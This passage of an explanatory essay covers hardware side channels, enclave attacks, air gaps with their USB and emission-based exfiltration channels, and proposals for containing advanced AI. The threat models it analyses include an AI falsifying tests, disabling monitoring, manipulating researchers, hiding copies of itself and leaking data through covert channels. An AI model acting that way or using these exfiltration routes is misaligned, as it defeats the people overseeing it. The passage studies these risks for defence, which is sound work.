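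4. The attacker measures how long each of the 256 places takes to read. The fastest one reveals the byte.

The program has the kind of check that OpenSSL lacked, and the check works as written. A proof about the program's code can be correct and still fail to rule out the leak, because the leak depends on timing.

Rowhammer instead violates the assumption that memory keeps what a program stores in it. Memory chips hold each bit as a tiny electrical charge, and reading one row of cells repeatedly and quickly can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers reported in 2014 that 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested had this problem. The next year, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used flipped bits to take over a Linux kernel from an ordinary program. Dullien's toy server, which an attacker could defeat with a single flipped bit, was therefore less artificial than it looked. Manufacturers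 have since added defences, but in 2025 another team still flipped bits in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules it tested, all from one manufacturer.

These attacks are usually harder to carry out than exploiting an ordinary software bug, but a smaller kernel does little to prevent them. Separate computers help more, because they don't share a cache or memory chips. Rushby's kernel was meant to make one computer indistinguishable from several separate ones, but shared hardware makes that difficult.

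### Enclaves and the chip maker

A club that rents its server has to trust the cloud company's hypervisor, management software and staff. A secure *enclave* is meant to remove that need. The processor encrypts part of the memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, though the operator could still switch the machine off. Newer versions protect a whole virtual machine. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, using a key that the chip maker vouches for, and the club could check this statement before sending any pictures.

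The club would then depend on the chip maker instead, including its processor design, internal software and handling of keys. Researchers showed in 2018 that an attack related to Spectre could extract secrets from Intel's enclaves, including the keys that sign these statements. An attacker who has such a key can vouch for a fake enclave, and customers will send their data to it.

In 2025 several academic teams broke enclaves on Intel and AMD processors by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The devices cost about $50 to $1,000. To protect large amounts of memory quickly, the processors encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. The attacks exploited this, because somebody who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values. In January 2026 another team described a flaw in AMD processors that let the machine's operator interfere with a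 protected virtual machine using software alone, and AMD released fixes.

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks like those of 2025 are outside their threat model. This is a serious limitation because the enclave was supposed to guard against the cloud company's own staff, who can most easily attach a device to a rented server. An enclave is still useful against an outsider who breaks into the hypervisor or an employee who never touches the machines, but it is not reliable protection against the owner of the data center.

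### AI and old, well-reviewed code

Most trusted code has not been proven correct. People rely on it partly because it is old and many experts have read it, but AI models have recently weakened that argument by finding flaws in such code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that the language model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for careful security reviews. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library that decodes video.

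Anthropic, which developed the model, says the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, in every major operating system and web browser, and nearly all without human guidance. The company has an interest in impressing people, and outsiders can check only the flaws it has disclosed. But the patched examples show that decades of expert review can miss a serious flaw.

Some maintainers have confirmed that such tools work. In March 2026 Mozilla and Anthropic reported that an earlier model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, wrote in October 2025 that AI-assisted tools had led to about 50 fixes there. But curl also received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026.

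Cheaper searching for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but it makes the size of the trusted code matter more. The maintainers of a 10,000-line kernel could search all of it repeatedly and might eventually run out of flaws to fix. Linux is so large, and grows so much each year, that its maintainers are unlikely to reach that point soon. Splitting a system would also limit the harm from flaws that attackers find first. Under Biggs and colleagues' method, a crash like the one in OpenBSD would stop only the network service on a microkernel.

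The benefit to defenders also depends on how quickly people install the fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so each one that an AI helps to produce makes machines that haven't installed it easier to attack.

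## Does an air gap remove the attack surface?

A computer that strangers can't reach over a network seems to need those fixes less urgently. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and less trusted systems. Militaries and nuclear power stations use air gaps to protect some of their most sensitive computers, and many proposals for containing an advanced AI start with one.

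The photography club can't put its picture server behind an air gap, because members have to upload to it. But it could keep an archive of the original files on a second, air-gapped computer in a locked cupboard. The administrator would have to remove any wireless card as well as the network cable. Once a month she would copy the new pictures to the archive using a USB drive.

A stranger on the internet could then no longer send anything directly to the archive. But the archive would still take in outside data every month, all of it from the server, which strangers can attack.

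### What still crosses the gap

| What crosses | Direction | Example from the club's archive |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Both | The monthly USB drive, which goes back to a connected computer afterwards |
| Maintenance laptops | Both | A technician plugs in a laptop to diagnose a fault |
| New hardware | In, and out when somebody returns or discards it | A replacement disk arrives, and the old one leaves with pictures still on it |
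| Updates | In | The administrator brings a new version of the operating system |
| People | Both | Somebody with a key to the cupboard copies the pictures, or installs a program |
| Physical emissions (sound, light, heat, radio) | Mostly out | The computer's cables give off faint radio signals |

An attacker only needs a way in to delete the archive, but stealing it usually also requires a way to get the pictures out. If the administrator used a new drive every month and destroyed it afterwards, malware on the drive could still wipe the archive, but it would need another way to send the pictures out.

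An insider can provide both. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* quotes the head of the Indian Air Force, Ashutosh Dixit, as saying that the threat to India's defence networks now comes from insiders, because air gaps prevent outsiders from mounting a cyber attack. He is probably right about insiders, but outsiders have attacked isolated networks many times.

Emissions can leak data without any malware. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant corner of the lab jumped whenever a cipher machine encrypted a letter. Bell engineers listened to a working army cipher centre from across the street, about 80 feet away, and recovered about three-quarters of its messages within hours. The US gave this kind of leak the codename TEMPEST, and its intelligence agencies still build their most secret rooms to prevent it.

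### Stuxnet and the USB drive

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers found in 2010. It travelled on USB drives and exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so it could start without anyone launching it. Most of the infected computers were in Iran. Its makers designed it for one industrial control system, and at the Natanz uranium-enrichment plant it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The makers couldn't count on sending it commands once it was inside, so they built the whole attack into the worm.

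The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 publicly known sets of malicious tools that could carry data across an air gap, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. ESET describes all of them as espionage tools, though it also mentions sabotage in at least one case.

All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, and all attacked Windows. To enter the isolated network or spread within it, over 75% used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, which starts a program when somebody plugs in a drive. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files in the decade before the review.

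Most of these tools worked through a connected computer, which the attackers might infect with an email attachment. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. Once the drive was used on the isolated network, the malware collected files and hid them on it. The connected computer sent the files to the attackers when the drive was plugged in again. In rarer cases there was no connected computer, and all the evidence pointed to an accomplice on site who plugged in a prepared drive.

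About half of the tools could only carry data out, so their makers had to decide in advance what to steal. The others could receive new commands on the drive, but most accepted only a few simple ones, such as to steal files whose names matched a pattern.

ESET found no confirmed case of attackers using sound, light or radio to cross an air gap, but this doesn't prove that nobody has done it. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the 17 sets of tools were in use for many years before anyone exposed them. USB malware is easier to discover than malware using those other channels, because it usually passes through a connected computer, where a security product may detect it.

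Attackers have continued to use USB drives since the review. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group linked to North Korea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*, the attack began with a malicious shortcut file, then used USB drives to carry commands into isolated systems and stolen data out. Five of the six tools were new to researchers, but the method was much the same as in earlier attacks.

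A second, less certain case is SnakeDisk, a USB worm described in IBM's *Hive0154, alias Mustang Panda, merilis backdoor Toneshell yang diperbarui*. IBM found the worm in August 2025 and connects it with a Chinese group. It runs only on computers with a Thai public internet address, and IBM suggests that its operators may be trying to reach air-gapped government systems. But a computer with no connection has no public address, so the worm would run only on a connected machine.

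### Sound, light and radio

Researchers have found many ways to make an isolated computer send data through its own hardware. Unlike the eavesdroppers of 1943, they must first infect the computer with malware that turns the data into a signal. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists this infection as a precondition, along with a receiver within range and no interference with the signal.

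The time an attacker needs to extract a secret depends on its size. At 1,000 bits per second, a 4,096-bit encryption key would take about 4 seconds, and one of the club's 3-megabyte pictures would take almost seven hours. A terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years.

The table below applies the same calculation to some published channels. The figures for heat and sound are from Park and colleagues. The others are from a comparison in *TrojPix* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who also built the last channel listed.

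| Channel | Bits per second | Distance | 4,096-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the processor | 0.002 | 0.4 m | 3 weeks | 110 million years |
| Sound from the power supply | 50 | 5 m | 82 seconds | 5,100 years |
| Indicator lights | 3,330 | 9 m | 1.2 seconds | 76 years |
| Radio signals from memory chips | 300,000 | 3 m | 0.01 seconds | 10 months |
| Radio signals from a video cable | 8.1 million | 20 m | 0.0005 seconds | 11 days |

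Most of these channels are far too slow or short-ranged to carry a terabyte, but four of the five could leak a key in under two minutes. Some AI developers rely on this difference when they limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold their models.

The last row shows a recent and very large improvement. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) reported that a video cable's emissions could carry data either up to 87.5 metres or at up to 21,600 bits per second. Zhang and colleagues report a peak of 8.1 million bits per second, measured at 20 metres, and a maximum range of 208 metres, where they recovered one complete packet outdoors. In a more realistic test, they sent a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres without errors in 41.6 seconds, or about 2 million bits per second. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick made little difference.

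These are the best results of researchers who controlled both ends of the channel. Park and colleagues expect a real attacker to do considerably worse, because the malware has to avoid notice and the receiver may be badly placed. Published figures can also differ. For a channel that uses hard disk noise, Zhang and colleagues give a distance of 20 metres, while Park and colleagues give 2.

It is hard to block every such channel, because almost any part of a computer that draws power gives off something measurable. Some secure sites ban loudspeakers so that malware can't send data as sound. Guri (2024), in *PIXHELL Attack*, got around such a ban by sending data 2 metres using the faint noise that a screen's components make. *SPECTER* (2026) demonstrates a channel that uses a computer's control over the power to its USB devices. Metal shielding blocks many radio signals, but low-frequency magnetic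 fields, which reach only short distances, can pass through it. When Zhang and colleagues wrapped extra shielding around the video cable, over 91% of the data still arrived correctly at 20 metres. They recommend replacing the cable with optical fibre, which removes the source of the signal.

But an attacker may find it much easier to hide data on a USB drive that leaves the building, which doesn't require a radio receiver across the street. A one-terabyte drive that leaves once a week can carry an average of 13 million bits per second, more than the fastest channel in the table. This may be why ESET found only USB drives. The club should therefore control what leaves on its drives before it worries about the noise from its screen. Emissions matter more at sites that never let drives back out.

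### One-way hardware

A *data diode* is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A simple one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no software can reverse the link. A firewall rule that blocks replies is weaker, because an attacker who takes over the firewall can change the rule.

A data diode's direction determines what it protects. A power station can install one that only sends data out, so that engineers at head office can monitor temperatures but nobody can use the link to reach the controls. Malware that arrived some other way could still send the station's secrets out through the diode. An intelligence agency can do the opposite, letting public documents into a secret network but nothing out through the link. A malicious document can still get in and do damage, but it can't send secrets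 back through the diode.

For the club's archive, the second arrangement would be better than USB drives. The server could send new pictures through the diode every night, and nobody would have to carry a drive that goes back to a connected computer. An attacker who controlled the server could still send a picture that exploits a flaw in the archive's software and then wipes the disk, but they couldn't use the link to copy the pictures out or learn whether the attack had worked.

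Diodes also complicate ordinary communication. When computers send data over the internet, the receiver usually confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats anything that got lost, but no confirmation can come back through a diode. Manufacturers therefore often add a computer on each side. The first gives the sender the replies it needs and may transmit everything several times, while the second reassembles the data and looks for gaps. Both computers parse outside input, so an attacker may be able to take them over, though the link would still work in only one direction. The hardware doesn't guarantee that every picture arrived, and the administrator would have to visit the cupboard to check.

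An organisation that needs traffic in both directions can use a *guard*, a device that passes only approved kinds of message. Like Rushby's censor, it can slow a leak but not stop it. Neither a diode nor a guard affects laptops, emissions, or people with a key to the cupboard.

### Late patches, manual transfers and unofficial connections

An isolated computer can't fetch its own updates, so it gets fixes only when somebody has time to carry them over. The delay matters less for flaws that attackers can exploit only over a network, but just as much for flaws in the code that reads USB drives or decodes pictures, because that code still handles outside data. In an ESET press release, the company's researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas says that an air gap gives extra protection but doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits. The delay does avoid most short-lived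 malicious releases, as the club's seven-day wait does.

Manual transfers can also be more dangerous than the connection they replace. Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* excerpts an interview with a man named Henkel about his time in the US Air Force. Staff planned missions on classified computers and carried the plans to the aircraft on CDs, and later on USB drives. They used the same drives on classified and unclassified machines. In Afghanistan, they bought the drives from local shops because that was easier than importing equipment. Henkel says enemies of the US began supplying those shops with infected drives. He was very junior, and says the officers he warned didn't listen.

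That account is one man's recollection, but the US military did have a serious infection of this kind in 2008. Somebody plugged an infected drive into a laptop with access to US Central Command, and a worm called Agent.BTZ spread through Defense Department computers. A 2016 report by two US agencies attributed the worm to Russian groups, though ESET notes that some experts doubt the usual attribution to one of those groups.

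A third drawback is that staff make their own connections. Byres (2013), in *The Air Gap*, quotes Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's centre for cybersecurity and communications. McGurk said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network that was really separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in some extreme cases.

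An unofficial connection may be worse than an official one, because nobody monitors it. The people who set up the computers behind it also assumed that no attacker could reach them, so those computers may lack passwords or years of security fixes.

### Is the industrial air gap a myth?

Byres, who specialised in the security of industrial control systems, argued that air gaps in most factories and utilities are a myth and that believing in them is dangerous. His argument starts from the point that no company can refuse all the updates and support its plant needs. For example, an engineering consultant sends a correction to the control program, a software company fixes a flaw in the program that displays the manuals, and the laboratory sends a better recipe for the product. The plant also needs updates for its operating systems and antivirus software, and sometimes remote help from a supplier.

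Byres concludes that cutting the network connection creates new paths that are just as easy to infect and harder to manage. Without a network connection, an engineer carries the files in on a USB drive, as happened with Stuxnet. If the company bans USB drives, the engineer brings a laptop, which may also be infected. The Slammer worm got into several control systems through a modem on a serial line, which seems like a safer route. Byres also points out that Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security notice and removed the recommendation a few months later.

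He made exceptions for trivial systems, such as his home thermostat, and perhaps for nuclear reactor controls. In a follow-up, Tofino Security's *SCADA Air Gaps*, he explained that technologies for separating networks are valuable as one layer among several. In his view, the myth is that a control system can be completely isolated.

Byres had a commercial interest in the question. Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) lists him as chief technology officer of Tofino Security, which sold firewalls for industrial networks. McGurk's figures are harder to dismiss, but they show only that many supposed air gaps don't exist and don't measure how well real ones work. The companies his teams assessed may not have been typical, and the figures are more than 13 years old.

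Defenders of air gaps reply that a few paths are easier to watch than many. A company with one approved way in can make everyone use it, record every file and inspect the drives, whereas a connected company has to watch traffic from the whole internet. ESET's review partly supports this reply. All 17 sets of tools used USB drives, so strict control of those drives would have made every one of these attacks harder.

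An air gap also makes an attacker's work slower and less certain. An intruder on a connected network can try something, see what happens and try again. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* points out that somebody who gets malware into an isolated control network on a USB drive receives no immediate feedback and can carry out only attacks prepared in advance. The paper therefore describes the likely attack as local, with a medium impact. Stuxnet shows that a prepared attack can still do great damage, but its makers needed detailed knowledge of the target's equipment that few attackers have.

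South Korea's government began separating its departments' internal networks from the internet in 2008. Park and colleagues cite reports from the government and financial authorities that security incidents fell significantly after the rules took effect. These authorities had an interest in the policy's success, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Attackers also broke into a Korean hydropower research institute in 2014 and the defence ministry in 2016. Separation may well have reduced ordinary attacks without stopping the most determined attackers.

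Byres and the defenders of air gaps agree that somebody should watch the remaining paths across the gap. His case is stronger than theirs for a factory that needs new files every day, but not for a system that rarely needs anything from outside.

### When disconnecting is a net gain

The number of transfers matters a great deal. Suppose that a connected archive has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and that every USB transfer to an isolated archive has a 0.05% chance of bringing in malware that works. These numbers are invented. If the transfers are independent, the yearly risk is:

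| Archive | Transfers per year | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | None | 2.0% |
| Isolated, monthly transfers | 12 | 0.6% |
| Isolated, weekly transfers | 52 | 2.6% |
| Isolated, nightly transfers | 365 | 16.7% |

The two designs are equally risky at about 40 transfers a year. But the transfers aren't independent, because a clean server produces one clean drive after another, so frequent transfers are probably less risky than the table suggests. The administrator can also make each transfer safer by turning off autorun, buying drives from a supplier she trusts, using them only for this job, and promptly installing fixes for the code that reads them.

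The calculation treats every break-in as equally bad, but disconnection is more useful against some harms than others. It works best when an attacker would need to steal a lot of data or control the system from moment to moment. It protects a short secret, such as an encryption key, less reliably, because the secret could leave on a scrap of paper or through a few seconds of radio emissions. It does little against deletion, which doesn't require getting any data out, so the club should keep another copy of its archive somewhere else.

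The administrator should also check that the archive is actually disconnected. She should look for forgotten cables, wireless cards and modems when she sets it up and after every repair, because a single overlooked connection could bring back the risk she meant to remove.

She is less likely to find a connection to the archive if people can do their work without one. An archive that members need only after a disk failure can stay disconnected in its cupboard for years. If members ask for their old originals every day, somebody will eventually run a cable to it. In that case, the club would be safer with a connected archive that it updates and monitors.

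## What has been proposed for containing an advanced AI?

An AI is useful only if somebody reads its answers, so any useful design for containing an advanced AI leaves at least one channel open. Most of the proposals are older than today's language models. Many concern a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, so they are supported more by arguments than by tests.

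### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use an untrusted author's program without letting it pass the customer's data to that author. Suppose the club runs its pictures through a stranger's program that guesses which town each one shows. Wrong guesses would give the club evidence for a complaint, but it would probably never find out if the program leaked the pictures.

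Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage.* The program writes the data to a file that its author can read later.
- *Legitimate channels.* The author has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can hide a few bits of data in the amount.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody meant for communication at all. For example, the program can make the computer busy or idle, and another program on the same machine can notice the difference.

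Some storage leaks are hard to recognise. Many systems block changes to a file while another program is reading it. The stranger's program can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, while the author's program keeps trying to change the file and notes whether the system refuses. Two more files can serve as clocks, so that each program can detect when the other is ready. The stranger's program can then send out a picture, bit by bit, without permission to write anything.

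A covert channel can carry data reliably however faint the signal is, as long as it has some effect. Suppose the author's program misreads the computer's workload 45% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If p is the error rate, information theory gives the channel's capacity as

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per signal, which is about 0.0072 bits here. At ten signals a second, with ideal coding, a 256-bit encryption key would take about an hour.

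Total isolation, under which the program may not call any other program, would prevent all this. Lampson considered it "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides in advance what goes into them. The club would fix the price and the running time, and a program that finished early would have to wait. Enforcing this may take a lot of resources, so a customer who can accept a small leak might only limit each channel's capacity. Both methods require a list of the channels, but Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

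Lampson's program is allowed to send its caller anything, because the caller already owns the data. An advanced AI might use that permitted channel to deceive or manipulate the caller, so closing every other channel doesn't make the AI safe.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AIs inside a simulated world and studying them there before deciding whether to let them out. In a "leakproof" version, no information would pass in either direction, so the AI couldn't learn about its makers or influence them. Chalmers concluded that this would be pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful, if only by letting them watch it.

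Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restated Chalmers's question as a version of Lampson's. He defined a confined AI as one that can't exchange information with the outside through any channel, legitimate or covert, without authorisation from the people in charge. He also proposed a protocol for communicating with such an AI, but claimed only that it "might delay" the harm.

### Oracles and the size of an answer

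An *oracle* is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). The operators can make an oracle's channel very narrow by allowing only a few possible answers to each question. If each question has k possible answers, n questions allow kⁿ messages. Twenty yes-or-no answers therefore allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages, or 20 bits of information.

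This calculation has to include everything that the AI controls and the reader can see:

| What the AI chooses, for each of 20 questions | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Yes, no or silence | 3.5 billion | 32 |
| One of ten options | 10²⁰ | 66 |
| Yes or no, and the second within a minute at which to answer | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 138 |
| 1,000 characters, from an alphabet of 64 | 2¹²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 120,000 |

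In the fourth row, the timing carries almost six times as much information as the answers. The operators can close this channel with masking, by collecting all the answers and displaying them together at noon.

Twenty bits are far too few for a persuasive speech or a copy of the AI, but they can still do a lot of harm. A chemist could ask an oracle twenty yes-or-no questions to pick one of about a million candidate drugs, and a hostile oracle could use its answers to steer her to the most poisonous one. She would be fairly safe if she then tested the compound on cells, as she would with any other candidate. An oracle is therefore most useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

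The restriction makes the AI much less useful for other work. A yes-or-no oracle can't explain its reasoning or write a report. To get a program of 10,000 characters, at 6 bits per character, an operator would have to ask 60,000 questions. She would then have a program written by the AI, with all the dangers that the narrow channel was supposed to prevent.

The person who reads the oracle's answers is also a dependency, because the system is safe only if that person handles them sensibly. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the oracle. Someone who has found many of its answers correct may stop checking them.

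In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested how well people resist persuasion. He played a boxed AI in a text conversation, while a volunteer who expected to refuse played the guard and decided whether to release it. Yudkowsky reports winning three of five games, but he never published the conversations. Five games are too few to establish how often people give in, but they show that some people who feel sure they would resist are wrong, even against a human opponent. Yudkowsky could also converse freely, which gave him a far wider channel than twenty bits.

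The companion paper describes oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs. The reasoning resembles Manadhata and Wing's theorem about attack surfaces, because an unrestricted AI can do everything the same AI can do as an oracle, and more. But this assumes that people behave the same way in both cases. If they believe the oracle is safely boxed, they may build a more dangerous one or check its answers less carefully, much as managers may take greater risks when they have more guards.

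### A container for tests

Developers who have just built a powerful AI need to find out whether it is safe before they use it as an oracle or for anything else. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses how to run those tests safely. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The three developed their answer into advice for engineers in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

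Their threat model starts from the theory that an AI with almost any goal will also try to survive, improve itself and gain resources, because these help with nearly everything else. If the theory is wrong, they think it may still serve as a rough upper limit on the difficulty. A container has to stop such an AI from doing any of the following:

- falsifying the tests or disabling the monitoring;
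- manipulating the researchers;
- taking more computing power than they gave it;
- hiding dormant copies of itself in the built-in software of hardware devices;
- breaking into computers on the internet.

An air gap directly prevents only the last of these. Babcock and colleagues consider it insufficient because it doesn't protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. Unlike the usual objection about USB drives, this one applies even if nothing unauthorised crosses the gap. If an AI can falsify its test results, its developers may connect it to the internet themselves, without it needing to escape.

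Babcock and colleagues recommend containing an AI within several nested layers. The AI might run in a programming language that restricts what its code can do, inside an operating-system sandbox, inside a virtual machine, on computers with no outside connection. It could attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones. The layers should differ in kind so that they share few weaknesses.

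The outer layers should also contain *tripwires*, which shut the AI down if they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire might detect that the AI has changed its own code. A semantic tripwire would detect that the AI is planning to deceive its developers, which requires a way to read its thoughts. Without tripwires, an AI could repeatedly try to break out and learn from each failure. Tripwires offer no protection, however, if the team switches them off after a few false alarms.

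Since few teams would accept the strictest measures, Babcock and colleagues describe three levels of containment:

| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Very little | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines | Teams that don't have an AGI but might create one unexpectedly |
| Medium | Noticeable, but not enough to make them fall far behind | Stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; outside supervision, tested with drills; specialised hardware | Teams that may have a human-level AGI |
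| Heavy | So high that the AI may lose most of its usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; encrypted computation; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Teams with a superintelligence |

This is more realistic than demanding heavy containment from everyone, because a company racing its competitors would probably refuse. But a team has to choose a level of containment before it has tested its AI, and may underestimate what the AI can do. Light containment is meant to hold only until the team notices it has made a breakthrough.

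Babcock and colleagues also warned that the available tools were weak. Every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. Isolation is even harder in AI development, which usually runs on many connected machines with graphics processors. The drivers for those processors have a complicated attack surface and need low-level access to the hardware.

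Two of Babcock and colleagues' assumptions don't fit today's language models. They expected researchers to control everything the AI learned from, and so be able to withhold books about psychology and computer security. Developers now train models on much of the public web, which has plenty of material on both subjects and includes published proposals for containing AI. A team can still hide the details of its own tripwires, but the general methods are hard to hide. Babcock and colleagues also expected only a few carefully screened people to deal with the AI directly, whereas companies now offer their models to the public.

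### Encryption, a sealed room and a nuclear reactor

The idea of running an AI as an encrypted computation comes from a December 2010 blog post by Paul Christiano. The proposal uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, Ana encrypts 12 by adding a secret 500, and 30 by adding a secret 700, so the computer receives 512 and 730. It adds them and returns 1,242. Ana subtracts 1,200, the sum of her two secrets, and gets 42, although the computer never had access to 12, 30 or 42. Full schemes can both add and multiply, which is enough for any calculation of a fixed length.

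In Christiano's box, the AI runs in encrypted form, and the key stays on another machine that decrypts only the final answer. The computer performs the same operations whatever values are encrypted, so the AI shouldn't be able to send signals by varying its running time or workload. This would close many of Lampson's covert channels without anyone having to list them. A flaw in the operating system would also be hard to exploit, since the AI can't control the encrypted numbers that the computer handles.

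The main drawback is that encrypted calculations are usually thousands of times slower than ordinary ones, which is a severe problem for AI models that already fill data centres. The key holder is also a new dependency, and somebody still has to read the AI's answer.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter (2020) tried to remove the AI's reason to influence the outside world. Their design, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, works in episodes:

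1. An operator enters a sealed room with the computer.
2. The AI communicates with the operator, who gives it rewards. It tries to maximise its total reward for this episode and cares about nothing later.
3. Opening the door ends the episode and fixes the total.

Anything the AI arranged outside would come too late to increase its reward, so it would gain nothing from having power there. This argument depends on the seal, because if the AI could send a message out during the episode, an accomplice might break in and raise the reward.

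The three researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the AI eventually stops seeking power outside the room. The delay is a serious limitation, because an AI that hasn't yet learned how its rewards work might wrongly believe that outside events affect them. The proof also concerns an idealised AI that needs an impractical amount of computing power. Finally, the operator leaves the room with whatever the AI has said, which could still be harmful even if the AI didn't plan any effect outside.

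Alexey Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* combines many of these ideas in one model based on safety engineering at nuclear power stations, which use successive barriers and automatic shutdowns. A *treacherous turn* is the point at which an AI that behaved well while weak starts to act against its makers. Turchin treats confinement as an additional safeguard and doesn't expect it to be enough.

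Unlike a reactor, an AI might look for gaps in its barriers, so failure rates from accidents can't show how well the same barriers would resist a deliberate escape attempt. Perrow's warning about added safeguards also applies to Turchin's model.

### What the impossibility proof rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a checker that takes any program and any input, and always correctly decides whether running the program will harm people. They then show that this checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable:

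1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T finishes.
4. Ask the checker whether the new program is harmful. If it is, T finishes, and if it isn't, T runs forever.
5. No program can determine this for every T and I, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is sound and is essentially an application of Rice's theorem. It rules out a checker that works for all possible programs, but developers only need to know about the one they have built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this point and compares it to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, seL4's developers could prove that their kernel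 matches its specification, although no method works for every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and that its input includes the state of the world. In their view, an AI restricted enough for formal verification couldn't help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. CSER answers that such problems aren't arbitrary, so developers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That may be true in principle, but the restriction would be a real sacrifice, since many of today's AI agents are useful because they write and run new programs.

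A time limit would sacrifice less. Melo, Máximo and colleagues note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic each time it runs, so it always finishes. An agent that calls the network in a loop might run forever, but a counter can stop the loop after a set number of steps. If the system always halts and its inputs have L bits, a checker could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. In practice this is infeasible, since even 300 bits (about 38 characters) allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs.

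Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a second program, the judge, check each output as it appears and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This works for any AI that always halts, and it doesn't require predicting what the AI will do. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and no existing program reliably recognises every harmful answer. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

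The proof also requires the checker to be exactly right. Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable only if its controls block it when it would do harm *and* allow it to run otherwise, so a box that never lets anything out fails the test even though it is safe. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* quotes Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the proof, as saying that the containment algorithm becomes "unusable". But a cautious checker could reject whatever it can't prove safe, as with the club's slideshows. The theorem doesn't settle whether that would rule out every useful AI.

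Step 3 of the proof works only if T does no harm while it runs, because otherwise the new program could be harmful even if T never finished. Alfonseca and colleagues justify that condition by treating T as isolated from the external world. The proof therefore assumes that a fully isolated program is harmless, so it can't also show that isolation fails.

Their closing claims are more modest than their title. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, and they note that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety. They worry that even a small error rate may be unacceptable for a superintelligence, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the theorem.

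Other impossibility arguments also depend on how much control they require. Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and gives five reasons it is unattainable. No one has complete control of Linux in this sense either, but sandboxes that run on it stop many attacks.

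### How much time does isolation buy?

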